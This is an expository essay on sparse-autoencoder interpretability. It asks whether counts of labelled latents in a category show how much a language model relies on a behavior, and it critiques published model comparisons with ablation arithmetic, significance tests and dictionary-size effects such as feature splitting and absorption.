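# Does the number of interpretable latents in a category show how much a language model relies on a behavior?

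## What is being counted, and what would it mean for a model to rely on it?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for the token, often thousands long, called its activation. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behavior from these numbers. One of their common tools splits each activation into a few learned units called latents. They then label each latent with the concept it seems to stand for, such as "text in French" or "refusing a request".

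Some researchers sort the labelled latents into categories and count them. If one model has more latents under "safety" than another, they take this as a sign that the model with more depends more on safety mechanisms. To judge that inference, we need to know where latents come from and what "depends on" could mean in a language model.

### Where latents come from

The obvious units to label would be the network's own neurons, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations from one place in the model, in the hope of finding cleaner units. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation $h$ into a long list of latent activations:

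$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

Training sets the weights $W_{enc}$ and $b_{enc}$, and the function $\sigma$ turns negative values into zeros. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original activation from whatever is left:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j d_j$$

Here $a_j$ is how strongly latent $j$ is active on this token, $d_j$ is its decoder direction (the vector it adds to the rebuilt activation), $b$ is a constant, and $M$ is the dictionary size. The rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ never matches the true activation $h$ exactly, so $h = \hat{h} + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a small model for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and the error accounted for between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

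Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on activity, $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j a_j$. It usually holds every $d_j$ at length one, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking the $a_j$ and lengthening the $d_j$ to compensate. The penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given token. A newer design drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest latent activations, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in the SAE primer that opens *Position*.

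Both versions of the objective favor latents that help reconstruct activations with only a few latents active at a time, without any reference to concepts or behavior. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore advise researchers to treat a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

The analyst also chooses $M$ before training starts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The number of latents is therefore a property of each dictionary rather than of the model.

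Latents do not match concepts one to one either. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists five latents that broadly refer to coffee, all in one layer of one SAE. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* that compact groups of latents carry each part of speech, and that these groups vary a good deal from one part of speech to the next.

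### From latents to a category count

An SAE's latents come with numbers but no labels. There can be millions of them, too many for people to label by hand, so a language model does it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran an SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent became active. To label each latent, they showed a language model 40 short excerpts with the activating tokens marked and asked what the excerpts had in common. They then used another prompt to test whether a language model, given only the label, could tell texts that activate the latent from texts that do not. They estimated that labelling costs about $200 per million latents.

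Many pipelines label a latent using only the texts that activate it most strongly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, uses a prompt containing the ten texts on which the latent is most active and a request for a description in one or two sentences. Paulo and colleagues found that labels made this way tend to be specific and accurate for the top examples but miss much of what activates the latent more weakly. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths sometimes produced labels too broad to mean anything.

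Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, carried the procedure through to a count. They wanted to know what had changed between Gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model from Google, and a version that had received further training on human preferences by a method called SimPO. Their steps were these:

1. Train a dictionary. They used crosscoders, a kind of SAE that learns from two models at once, with 114,688 latents, and paired each chat model with the base model that both came from.
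2. Select latents. They kept those that appeared specific to the chat model in each pair, 113 for the original and 92 for the SimPO version.
3. Label them. Claude 3 Opus, another language model, received the texts that activated each latent most and wrote a name and a description.
4. Sort the labels. A second prompt grouped the descriptions into 30 categories, which fall under seven broader classes.
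5. Count the latents in each category.
6. Normalise, by dividing each category count by the number of all labelled latents. The result is the category share.

"Hallucination detection", the category for latents that seem to register made-up information, had a share of 3.57 percent in the original chat model and 1.12 percent in the SimPO version. The paper reports this as a fall of 68.5 percent and concludes that the extra training reduced the model's emphasis on managing hallucinations. That last step takes a count of labels and turns it into a claim about how a model works. Boughorbel and colleagues themselves list among their limitations that the analysis cannot definitively establish a causal link between such differences and performance. (A share has a further quirk: it can fall while the category keeps every one of its latents, if other categories gain some.)

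### Representing, activating, relying

A model can hold information about a concept without using it. The classic demonstration is *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which predates SAEs and studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read grammatical properties from BERT's activations, then erased each property from the activations and checked whether BERT still predicted words correctly. A classifier could tell where phrases begin with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for always guessing the most common answer. Erasing that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94 percent, while erasing coarse parts of speech cut it to 62 percent. In a second run, with the target word hidden from BERT as in its training, erasing where phrases begin still lowered accuracy by less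 than one percentage point. Across the six properties tested, how accurately a classifier could read a property had no detectable relation to how much erasing it reduced word-prediction accuracy.

Any damage to an activation might hurt a model, whatever information it removes, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions. For coarse parts of speech, the random deletion lowered accuracy only to 90 percent, so most of the damage from the original deletion came from losing the grammatical information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), a follow-up that reproduced the overall pattern, lists the requirements for reliance in order: the model contains the information, it does worse without it, it does worse than after a random removal of the same size, and it recovers when the information is put back.

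How strongly a latent activates is no better a guide to how much the model relies on it. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. To reach the answer, Sacramento, one has to get from Bryant to Los Angeles, then to California, then to its capital. They switched off each active latent in turn and measured the effect on the answer. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers was in the top five by effect but 70th by activity. This is a single prompt, and they call it somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that the rankings by activity and by effect can differ.

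Reliance needs a causal definition. A model relies on a category to the extent that removing the category's contribution from the model changes a stated behavior on stated inputs. The behavior and inputs must be stated because a model may rely heavily on its "French" latents to choose the language of a reply and hardly at all to add numbers correctly.

### Writing reliance down

Removing a latent's contribution is called ablation. Since latent $j$ adds $a_j d_j$ to the activation, ablating it means replacing

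$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - a_j d_j$$

and letting the later layers run on the altered activation. For a whole category $C$, the analyst subtracts the contributions of all its latents together:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - \sum_{j \in C} a_j d_j$$

Ablation sets the chosen latents to zero and leaves everything else in place, including the error $\varepsilon$. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defends the choice of zero because a sparse latent is already at zero unless it contributes something, which is not true of an ordinary neuron. Ablation has its own faults, but it is the right kind of measurement for reliance.

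Now let $m$ be a measure of the behavior, for instance the probability of a certain answer. The effect of an ablation is the drop in $m$, averaged over the chosen inputs. (Marks and colleagues use the same quantity with the sign reversed.) Write $R$ for the effect of ablating the whole category, $N$ for the number of latents in it, and $r$ for the mean effect of ablating one of them alone. Then

$$R = N \times r + I$$

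where $I$, the interaction, is whatever the single ablations fail to account for. The identity holds by definition, so no experiment could refute it. Its use is that it separates the count from everything else that goes into reliance.

For example, someone might ask a chat model in French for a pancake recipe. The behavior of interest is that the model replies in French. The dictionary has 20 latents for food (flour, eggs, frying and so on) and 2 for the French language. All numbers in this example are invented, and effects are in percentage points.

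| Category | $N$ | $r$ | $I$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| French, if the effects simply add | 2 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| French, if either latent is enough alone | 2 | 1 | 58 | 60 |
| French, if the reply needs both | 2 | 60 | −60 | 60 |

There are ten times as many food latents as French latents, but the model relies thirty times as much on the French ones. The last two rows show why $I$ cannot be ignored: single ablations would make the French latents appear to have almost no effect in one case and would count the same damage twice in the other. Barez and colleagues similarly note that a latent may fail a test of necessity because redundant latents express the same concept. If the behavior of interest were mentioning eggs in the recipe, the model might well rely more on the food latents, even though the counts would be the same.

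A count can rank categories, or models, by reliance only if $r$ is about equal across them and $I$ is small. If $I$ is zero and category A has more latents than category B, A also has the greater reliance exactly when $r_A/r_B$ is larger than $N_B/N_A$. If A has ten times as many latents, its average latent can be several times weaker and the ranking still holds. If A has only 20 percent more, its average latent must be nearly as strong as B's or stronger. Two related models often have similar counts, which makes the condition harder to meet.

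There is little reason to expect $r$ to be equal across categories. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, picks the verb form that agrees with a subject ("the parents are"). Fewer than 100 nodes, meaning latents and error terms at particular positions in the text, accounted for most of the model's performance, and ablating only a few of them destroyed it. When performance depends on so few nodes, a category's $r$ depends on whether it contains one of them. But this was a grammatical task in a tiny model, so the result doesn't show how much $r$ differs between categories like safety and coding in a large one.

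### Two practical conditions

The identity assumes that category $C$ contains the right latents. Labels describe the texts that activate a latent, but reliance concerns the latent's effect on the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares the two for 215 latents with well-supported descriptions of both, and finds that the input description often misses the output effect. For example, one latent activates on text about program eligibility and promotes the words "apply" and "file". Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes a model produce words about reputation but whose activating texts have no simple description, so a labeller given only those texts could easily put it in the wrong category.

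Latents that respond to surface wording can also inflate the count. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) does not classify a latent as a reasoning latent if it also activates on words like "therefore" in text that contains no reasoning. A labeller without that test would count such latents as "reasoning", which would raise $N$ but add little or nothing to $R$. The gap between a latent's label and the model's behavior can be even wider for safety categories. Templeton and colleagues warn that there is a difference "between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying", and a latent labelled "deception" could belong to any of these.

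The dictionary must also cover the behavior. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. Information about the missing boroughs is still in the activations. A model can represent a concept by combining broader ones, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The information may instead be in the error $\varepsilon$. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the main stream of activations in Pythia-70M, performance suffered severely. In either case, the category count for the concept and the measured $R$ could both be zero even though the model depends on the concept.

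## How have category counts been used to compare models?

The most detailed example is a comparison of Gemma-2-9b-it with its SimPO version, which Boughorbel and colleagues presented in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The SimPO version scores higher on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Besides the 68.5 percent fall in hallucination detection, the researchers reported that SimPO training strengthened safety mechanisms by 32.8 percent, multilingual capabilities by 43.8 percent and instruction following by 151.7 percent, and weakened the model's emphasis on describing itself by 44.1 percent. Their conference poster uses the same kind of figures to describe what SimPO "enhances" or "loses". All of these percentages are changes in category share, not measurements of what the models do.

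### The design

Boughorbel and colleagues first trained a crosscoder directly on the two chat models. They found no latent that clearly belonged to only one model. They suggest that once a model has learned to follow instructions, further training like SimPO adjusts surface preferences and adds few new internal representations.

The researchers therefore switched to crosscoders that pair each chat model with the base model. The crosscoders were trained on layer 20 activations from 200 million tokens of web text and chat logs, and used about 100 latents per token. To pick out the latents specific to each chat model, the researchers used a method from *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that estimates how strongly each latent is present in each model. They found the 113 latents for the original chat model and 92 for the SimPO version this way.

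In the new design, the two sets of latents come from separately trained dictionaries, and latents in one are not matched to latents in the other. So if a category has four latents in the original model and one in the SimPO version, it doesn't follow that SimPO training removed three.

The counts also cover only about one in a thousand of the 114,688 latents in each dictionary. They leave out all latents that a chat model shares with the base model, including any safety latents the base model already had. A safety share of 16 percent is therefore 16 percent of the few latents counted. If SimPO training made the model rely more on these shared latents, the category counts could stay the same.

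### The counts behind the percentages

The paper gives shares rather than counts, but the counts can be worked out. Every share listed for the SimPO version matches a whole number of latents out of 89, and every share for the original matches a whole number out of 112. No other totals up to the stated 92 and 113 fit. For example, the smallest share listed for the SimPO version is 1.12 percent, which is one latent out of 89, while one out of 92 would be 1.09 percent. The inferred totals are slightly lower than the stated ones, so three latents from the SimPO set and one from the original set seem to have been dropped before the counting.

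| Category or class | Original (of 112) | SimPO (of 89) | Published change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |
| Template following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Safety and content moderation (class) | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Linguistic capabilities (class) | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Information processing (class) | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| Format and structure control (class) | 12 | 10 | +4.9% |

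Instruction following has the same counts as template following, 2 and 4. So the largest headline figure, +151.7 percent, comes from two extra latents, and the rise in safety mechanisms comes from one.

Most of the rise in safety comes from the denominator. If a category has $n_1$ latents in the original and $n_2$ in the SimPO version, the ratio of its shares is

$$\frac{n_2/89}{n_1/112} = \frac{n_2}{n_1} \times 1.258$$

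Because the total number of latents shrank, a category that keeps the same number of latents shows a 25.8 percent increase in its share of the total. Safety latents went from 18 to 19, an increase of 5.6 percent, but their share rose by 32.8 percent. Information processing lost three latents, and its share still rose by 6 percent. Only two of the seven categories gained any latents, and each gained one.

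The researchers also analyzed a third version of the model, trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), another method of training on human preferences. They report that DPO improved quality control and interaction management but somewhat reduced safety, and they take the contrast with SimPO as evidence that their method applies more widely. The DPO shares are consistent with a total of 109 latents, close to the original's 112, so the change in the total distorts the comparison much less here. The counts are still small. Safety fell from 18 latents to 16, and the 12 percent fall in the share for linguistic capabilities reflects a drop from 7 latents to 6.

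The DPO and SimPO versions each have 16 latents in the information processing category. Both were compared with the same original model, but the published change is −13 percent for DPO in one table and +6 percent for SimPO in the other.

With counts this small, one labelling decision can change the result a great deal. If one more SimPO latent had been labelled hallucination detection, that category's share would have fallen by 37 percent instead of 68.5 percent. A latent could plausibly have been labelled differently, because two of the paper's categories are similar. "Hallucination detection" covers recognizing factual inaccuracies in the model's output, while "factual verification" covers checking claims against the information provided. Factual verification rose from 2 latents to 3. If the two categories were merged, the counts would be 6 and 4, and the combined share would fall by 16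 percent.

### Could chance produce these differences?

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two small counts. The two models have 201 labelled latents in total, 112 in the original and 89 in the SimPO version. Five of them are hallucination latents, four in the original and one in the SimPO version. If the hallucination label were assigned at random to five of the 201 latents, a split at least as unlikely as this one would occur 39 percent of the time (p = 0.39). The p-value is 0.41 for template following and 0.36 for the safety class.

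A chi-squared test can also compare all seven classes at once. It measures how far the counts depart from what we would expect if both sets of latents had the same mix of classes, and gives a p of about 0.9. The two sets are about as similar in composition as two random draws from the same pool would be.

The counts give very little reason to believe that SimPO training changed how the model handles hallucinations, but the test could easily have missed a large change. With only five latents in total, p would have been about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, even if the original model had had all five and the SimPO version none.

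A significance test is appropriate even though the researchers counted every model-specific latent they found, because their conclusions are about the models, and a crosscoder trained again might find a different set. The test probably makes differences look more significant than they are, since it treats latents as independent. When a dictionary covers one concept with several narrow latents, those latents tend to appear together, so counts vary more than the test assumes.

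The detailed results also have a selection effect, because they list the largest changes among 30 categories, many of which can have only a handful of latents. When counts are this small, the largest changes will usually look dramatic in percentage terms, even if nothing underlying has changed.

### Do the leaderboard scores agree?

Boughorbel and colleagues compare their percentages with outside evidence, the scores LMArena publishes for different kinds of prompts. LMArena also publishes scores corrected for style, such as the length of an answer. With that correction, the SimPO version gained 15 points overall. A category share is relative to the other categories, so a fair comparison depends on whether the model gained more or less than 15 points in the matching area.

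The changes in category counts partly match the changes in scores. The SimPO version gained 27 points in Chinese, 27 in German and 20 in English, which fits the rise in the linguistic capabilities category. It gained only 6 points in coding and lost 12 in math, which the researchers connect with a 17.4 percent fall in the technical capabilities category.

That 17.4 percent figure, however, covers a whole class called "specialized capabilities", which has no category for math and includes creative writing, where the SimPO version gained 26 points. Instruction following matches the scores less well. Its share rose more than any other category's, yet its LMArena score rose by 8 points, about half the overall gain. The languages match better, but the rise in their class comes from a single latent. The comparison has no score categories for safety or hallucination, so two of the paper's most striking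 claims have no outside check.

The leaderboard result also differs between versions of the paper: the style-corrected math score rose by 11 points in an earlier copy but fell by 12 in the published version. Both versions give the same latent percentages and describe the drop in technical capabilities as reflected in the LMArena scores. That description isn't absurd for the earlier copy, since a rise of 11 was still below the overall gain at the time, but a comparison loose enough to fit both results can't give the counts much support.

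Besides their caveat about causation, the researchers qualify their headline figures by warning that the patterns might not hold for other models or kinds of training. They also say that intervening on crosscoder latents can test whether those latents cause a behavior, though they don't do this for the categories they count.

### Other comparisons that read counts as behavior

In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) tried to explain why Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often refuses to argue conservative positions that Gemma-2-9b-it will argue. Across 126 political statements, 18,458 of Gemma's latents were active at least once, compared with 4,412 of Llama's. Gemma averaged 7.3 times as many active latents per statement. Kabir concludes that Gemma has about 7.3 times more political features, and that Llama refuses because it lacks the necessary internal representations.

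But this count includes every latent that was active on the statements, so it would include a latent for commas or for the start of a question. When Kabir kept only latents that were more active on one set of political answers than on a contrasting set, Gemma's lead shrank to a factor of 2 to 2.5.

The two dictionaries also come from different projects. Kabir notes that they are the same size and learned from comparable text, so neither factor explains the gap. The gap could also arise because one dictionary allows more latents to be active on each token, which will produce a higher count on any text, political or not.

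Unlike Boughorbel and colleagues, Kabir also ran an ablation. Switching off 71 of Gemma's most salient political latents made it refuse much more often on most topics. This is evidence that those latents matter, although Kabir acknowledges that some of the failures may reflect a more general loss of ability. Switching off 71 other active latents for comparison would help show whether the effect is specific to political content. The experiment didn't test the other 18,387 latents, so it isn't evidence that they contribute to Gemma's willingness to argue.

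Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a third comparison in an appendix to *Less is Enough*, a paper on generating training data. They counted toxicity-related latents in three chat models. Mistral-7B-Instruct had the most and Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the fewest explicitly toxic ones, with Llama in between. They conclude that Mistral's weaker safety alignment lets toxic representations stay active, while Qwen's stronger alignment suppresses them.

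Li and colleagues treat a high count of toxicity latents as a bad sign, whereas Boughorbel and colleagues treat a high count of safety latents as a sign of better safety. But the two categories may contain similar latents. One of the toxicity latents that Li and colleagues describe activates on questions about which bank or house would be best to rob. Boughorbel and colleagues put a latent that identifies requests about illegal activities under "harmful content detection", which is part of their safety class. So a latent of this kind would count toward safety in one paper and against it in the other. The count can't settle which reading is right, because that depends on whether the model refuses the request or helps with it once the latent is active.

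The paper is not entirely clear about what the numbers measure. The appendix text discusses activated latents, but the chart's caption calls them "missing features", which elsewhere in the paper means latents that a training dataset fails to activate. If the caption is right, Qwen would have the fewest missing features. That would fit the paper's finding that, before the researchers added their synthetic data, Qwen was the best of the three models at detecting toxic requests and Mistral was the worst.

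By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) counts the latents that are active across nearly all examples of a task but does not use the counts to rank SAE designs, because activation patterns and sparsity differ between designs. The counts range from 4 to 78, depending on the task and the design. The paper uses ablation to measure what the latents contribute.

### The best case for counting

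Category counts are attractive mainly because researchers don't need to know in advance what to look for. Boughorbel and colleagues first tried training simple classifiers on the activations of small models, using about 100 datasets. Even the small models did well on many of them, so the classifiers revealed few differences. Classifiers can also find only the properties that someone thought to build a dataset for. A crosscoder doesn't need the properties specified in advance, so its latents might reveal a change that no one had thought to test.

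Counting also takes little work once the dictionary exists. Li and colleagues trained an SAE in about four and a half hours on four high-end graphics processors, and could then reuse it across several tasks. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) used a language model to sort latents into alignment and style for about 20 dollars. It then ablated categories in a model steered with the SimPO objective. Ablation takes more work because it needs a suitable test of behavior for every category and many runs of the model. With 30 categories, it makes sense to start with a quicker method, such as counting, to decide which ones to ablate.

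These are good reasons to use counts for finding hypotheses. Treating counts as evidence about reliance requires a further argument. The most promising one is that training may assign more latents to whatever a model represents in more detail. A model that distinguishes ten kinds of unsafe request might need ten latents where a cruder model needs one, and the finer distinctions might affect its behavior.

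Some models contain "experts", small subnetworks of which only a few run on each token, and counting them offers a suggestive parallel to counting latents. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three layers of one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and in one layer grouped the 128 experts by the latents they mainly drive. The groups were very unequal in size, with large ones for code, mathematics and text formatting. Within a group, experts specialized in different parts of the subject. For example, one handled Java and another handled the code for web pages. The number of experts in a domain seems to reflect how finely the model divides it.

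Unlike latents, though, which belong to a dictionary trained afterwards, experts are parts of the model itself. The same study also illustrates how counting units without weighting them can mislead. The model selects eight experts for each token, and a simple count gives them equal weight. But when Zhuo and colleagues measured how much each expert contributed to the active latents in the same layer, the largest contributor supplied 51 percent on average and the smallest 0.5 percent.

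The best quantitative support for counting comes from the main experiments of Li and colleagues. They measured what fraction of task-relevant latents a training dataset activated, and compared this with how well a model performed after training on that dataset. The correlation was 0.95 for detecting toxic requests and ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 across their other tasks. In this setting, a plain count gave similar results to weighting each latent by how often or how strongly it was active.

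But that correlation used a single dictionary and varied only the training data, so every dataset's count was based on the same list of latents, with the same labels and total. When researchers compare two models using a separate dictionary for each, the list of latents also changes, so a difference in the counts could come from the models or from the dictionaries.

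## What happens to the count when the dictionary is made larger?

To see how much the dictionary alone can change a count, we can keep the model fixed and vary only the dictionary size $M$.

### One latent becomes three

Base64 represents computer data, such as an image, as ordinary characters. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier work in which a small dictionary had one latent for base64 text. A larger dictionary had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text. This effect, called feature splitting, would triple the count for a base64 category without any change in the model.

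A toy case from Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, shows why training favors splitting. Take two yes-or-no concepts, $A$ and $B$, such as "this token is in base64" and "this token is a digit". If each has its own latent, a base64 digit activates both, and the average number of active latents per token is $p_A + p_B$, where $p$ is how often a concept occurs. Now suppose the dictionary has three latents instead, for "only $A$", "only $B$" and "both". The third points in the combined direction, so the reconstruction is just as good, but no token ever activates more than one latent. The average falls to

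$$p_A + p_B - p_{A \wedge B}$$

which is lower whenever the two concepts ever occur together.

The usual training penalty adds up activation strengths instead of counting active latents, but splitting lowers it too. If the two directions have length one and are at right angles, the penalty for a base64 digit is $1 + 1 = 2$ with separate latents and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ with a combined one. The combined latent takes up an extra place in the dictionary, and a larger dictionary has room for it. Adding it raises the number of latents for base64 from one to two, and does the same for digits. A pipeline that puts each latent in only one category would have to assign the combined latent to either base64 or digits.

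Ayonrinde and colleagues think splitting is useful when it draws a new distinction, but wasteful when it produces, for example, dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts. They propose choosing the dictionary with the shortest description length, meaning the one that describes the activations in the fewest bits. With $K$ active latents per token, a description takes at most about $K(B + \log_2 M)$ bits, where $B$ is the number of bits for one activation strength and $M$ is the number of latents in the dictionary. $M$ matters because specifying which latents are active takes more bits in a larger dictionary. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they estimate 1,405 bits per token for a dictionary of 25,000 latents with 65 active. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would need 13,993 bits, even though only one latent would be active at a time.

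This criterion allows splitting only when the concepts are correlated enough. Suppose $A$ and $B$ each occur on 10 percent of tokens. If they are independent, splitting lowers the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If they occur together on 8 percent of tokens, splitting lowers the description length to 0.69 bits. A rule like this would make the choice of $M$ less arbitrary. But it only measures how compactly a dictionary describes activations, so the resulting count still wouldn't measure the latents' effect on the model's output.

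### Absorption, composition and hedging

Sometimes a general latent remains but stops activating on certain cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied how Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, identifies the first letter of a word. One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S" and activated on most words that begin with S, but on "short", a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the general latent was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction.

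To check that the model used this contribution, the researchers ablated the latents active on the word "short". The "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the letter S. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

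The effect of absorption on a count depends on the label of the narrower latent. If a latent for the name "Lily" takes over from a latent for female names, a labeller will probably still put it under names, so the count for names rises. But a labeller would probably put the "short" latent under words about size, so the count for spelling would not rise, even though the model uses the latent to spell. The measured reliance $R$ would also understate how much the model relies on spelling latents, because ablating the spelling category would leave the "short" latent in place.

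Composition occurs when a larger dictionary uses latents for combinations of concepts instead of a separate latent for each concept. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary could represent them with six latents, one for each color and shape, while a larger one could use nine, one for each combination such as "blue square". With ten colors and ten shapes, the total would go from 20 to 100. Composition can therefore greatly increase a category's count, but it can also reduce the count for color to zero if the labeller puts every combination under shape.

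Small dictionaries have a different problem, called hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial data containing two concepts, the second of which occurred only with the first. The latent should ideally have represented only the first concept, but it mixed in about a quarter as much of the second. This happened because rebuilding both concepts imperfectly gives a lower squared reconstruction error than rebuilding one perfectly and missing the other.

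Hedging lowers the count, because the second concept has no latent of its own. It also distorts $r$, the mean effect of ablating one latent, because ablating the first concept's latent also removes part of the second concept.

To measure hedging in real language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They then measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained even at 65,536, the largest size they tested. An analyst therefore can't get a neutral count by choosing a small dictionary, because a smaller dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging.

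### How much of a larger dictionary is new?

A larger dictionary also has latents for concepts that a smaller one lacks. To separate these new latents from finer versions of old ones, Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling in size from 768 latents to 98,304. They also used two existing dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Their method, SAE stitching, copies a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information and now adds it twice. There are too many combinations of latents to test, so the researchers used cosine similarity as a shortcut. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, they classified a latent as new if its decoder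 direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. For Gemma, the threshold was 0.4.

One of the new latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary activates on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the 768-latent dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.35, activates on words like "suggest" and "note".

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites this work for the finding that only one third of latents are new when a dictionary doubles in size. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask's earlier write-up of the experiments, similarly classifies about 35 percent of latents as new and 65 percent as identical to old ones or finer versions of them. The share of new latents was higher, at 43 percent (657 of 1,536), when the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents.

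The exact share depends on the threshold, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. When they inserted the 657 new latents one at a time, 628 improved the reconstruction, as expected. But so did 281 of the 879 latents they had classified as old information.

"Only one third" may also make splitting sound more common than it is. If a dictionary doubles from 100 latents to 200 and 35 percent of the 200 are new, then 70 are new and the other 130 cover what the original 100 did. On average, concepts already in the smaller dictionary would get about 30 percent more latents. If that held for each of the seven doublings from 768 to 98,304, the number of latents for those original concepts would grow about sixfold. This calculation is rough, because the share of new latents varies and some old latents may have no counterpart in the larger dictionary, but it shows roughly how much a count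 can grow while the model stays the same.

Leask and colleagues also tested whether latents in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler parts. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the dictionary with 49,152 latents. It rebuilt each direction from about 4 of its 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with "E". The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary about the size of the meta-SAE.

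Given the labels of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the matching latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The breakdown is far from complete, since the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, but it shows how much a single label can leave out. An Einstein latent could reasonably go under science, fame or Germany, and a count that allows one category per latent will include it in only one of them.

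### Does splitting reveal real distinctions?

Someone who favors counting could reply that splitting reflects how finely the model represents a category, since a dictionary can separate base64 digits from base64 letters only if the model's activations for them differ. "A is for Absorption", the paper that identified absorption, doesn't treat all splitting as a problem either. In one of its dictionaries, "starts with L" had split into a latent for lowercase "l" and one for uppercase "L", and the paper notes that either the single latent or the split pair could be more useful, depending on the context.

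*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this reply. In a basic SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations, so one latent can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates all of the concept's activations from everything else. If no such boundary exists, a combination of latents that are active together can sometimes pick out the concept, but for some concepts no combination works. The number of latents a concept needs therefore depends partly on how the model arranges its activations.

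However, the training objective can force splitting regardless of how the model organizes its concepts. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that every pair of latents in an optimal dictionary must meet. For example, a dictionary might have a latent for "dog" and one for "labrador", with an angle $\theta$ between their decoder directions. If we subtract the labrador latent's average activation and rescale so that "off" equals $-1$, the condition requires $-\cos\theta$ to lie within the range of values the labrador latent takes while the dog latent is off. The labrador latent is always off when the dog latent is off, so that range contains only $-1$. Then $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two directions would have to be identical.

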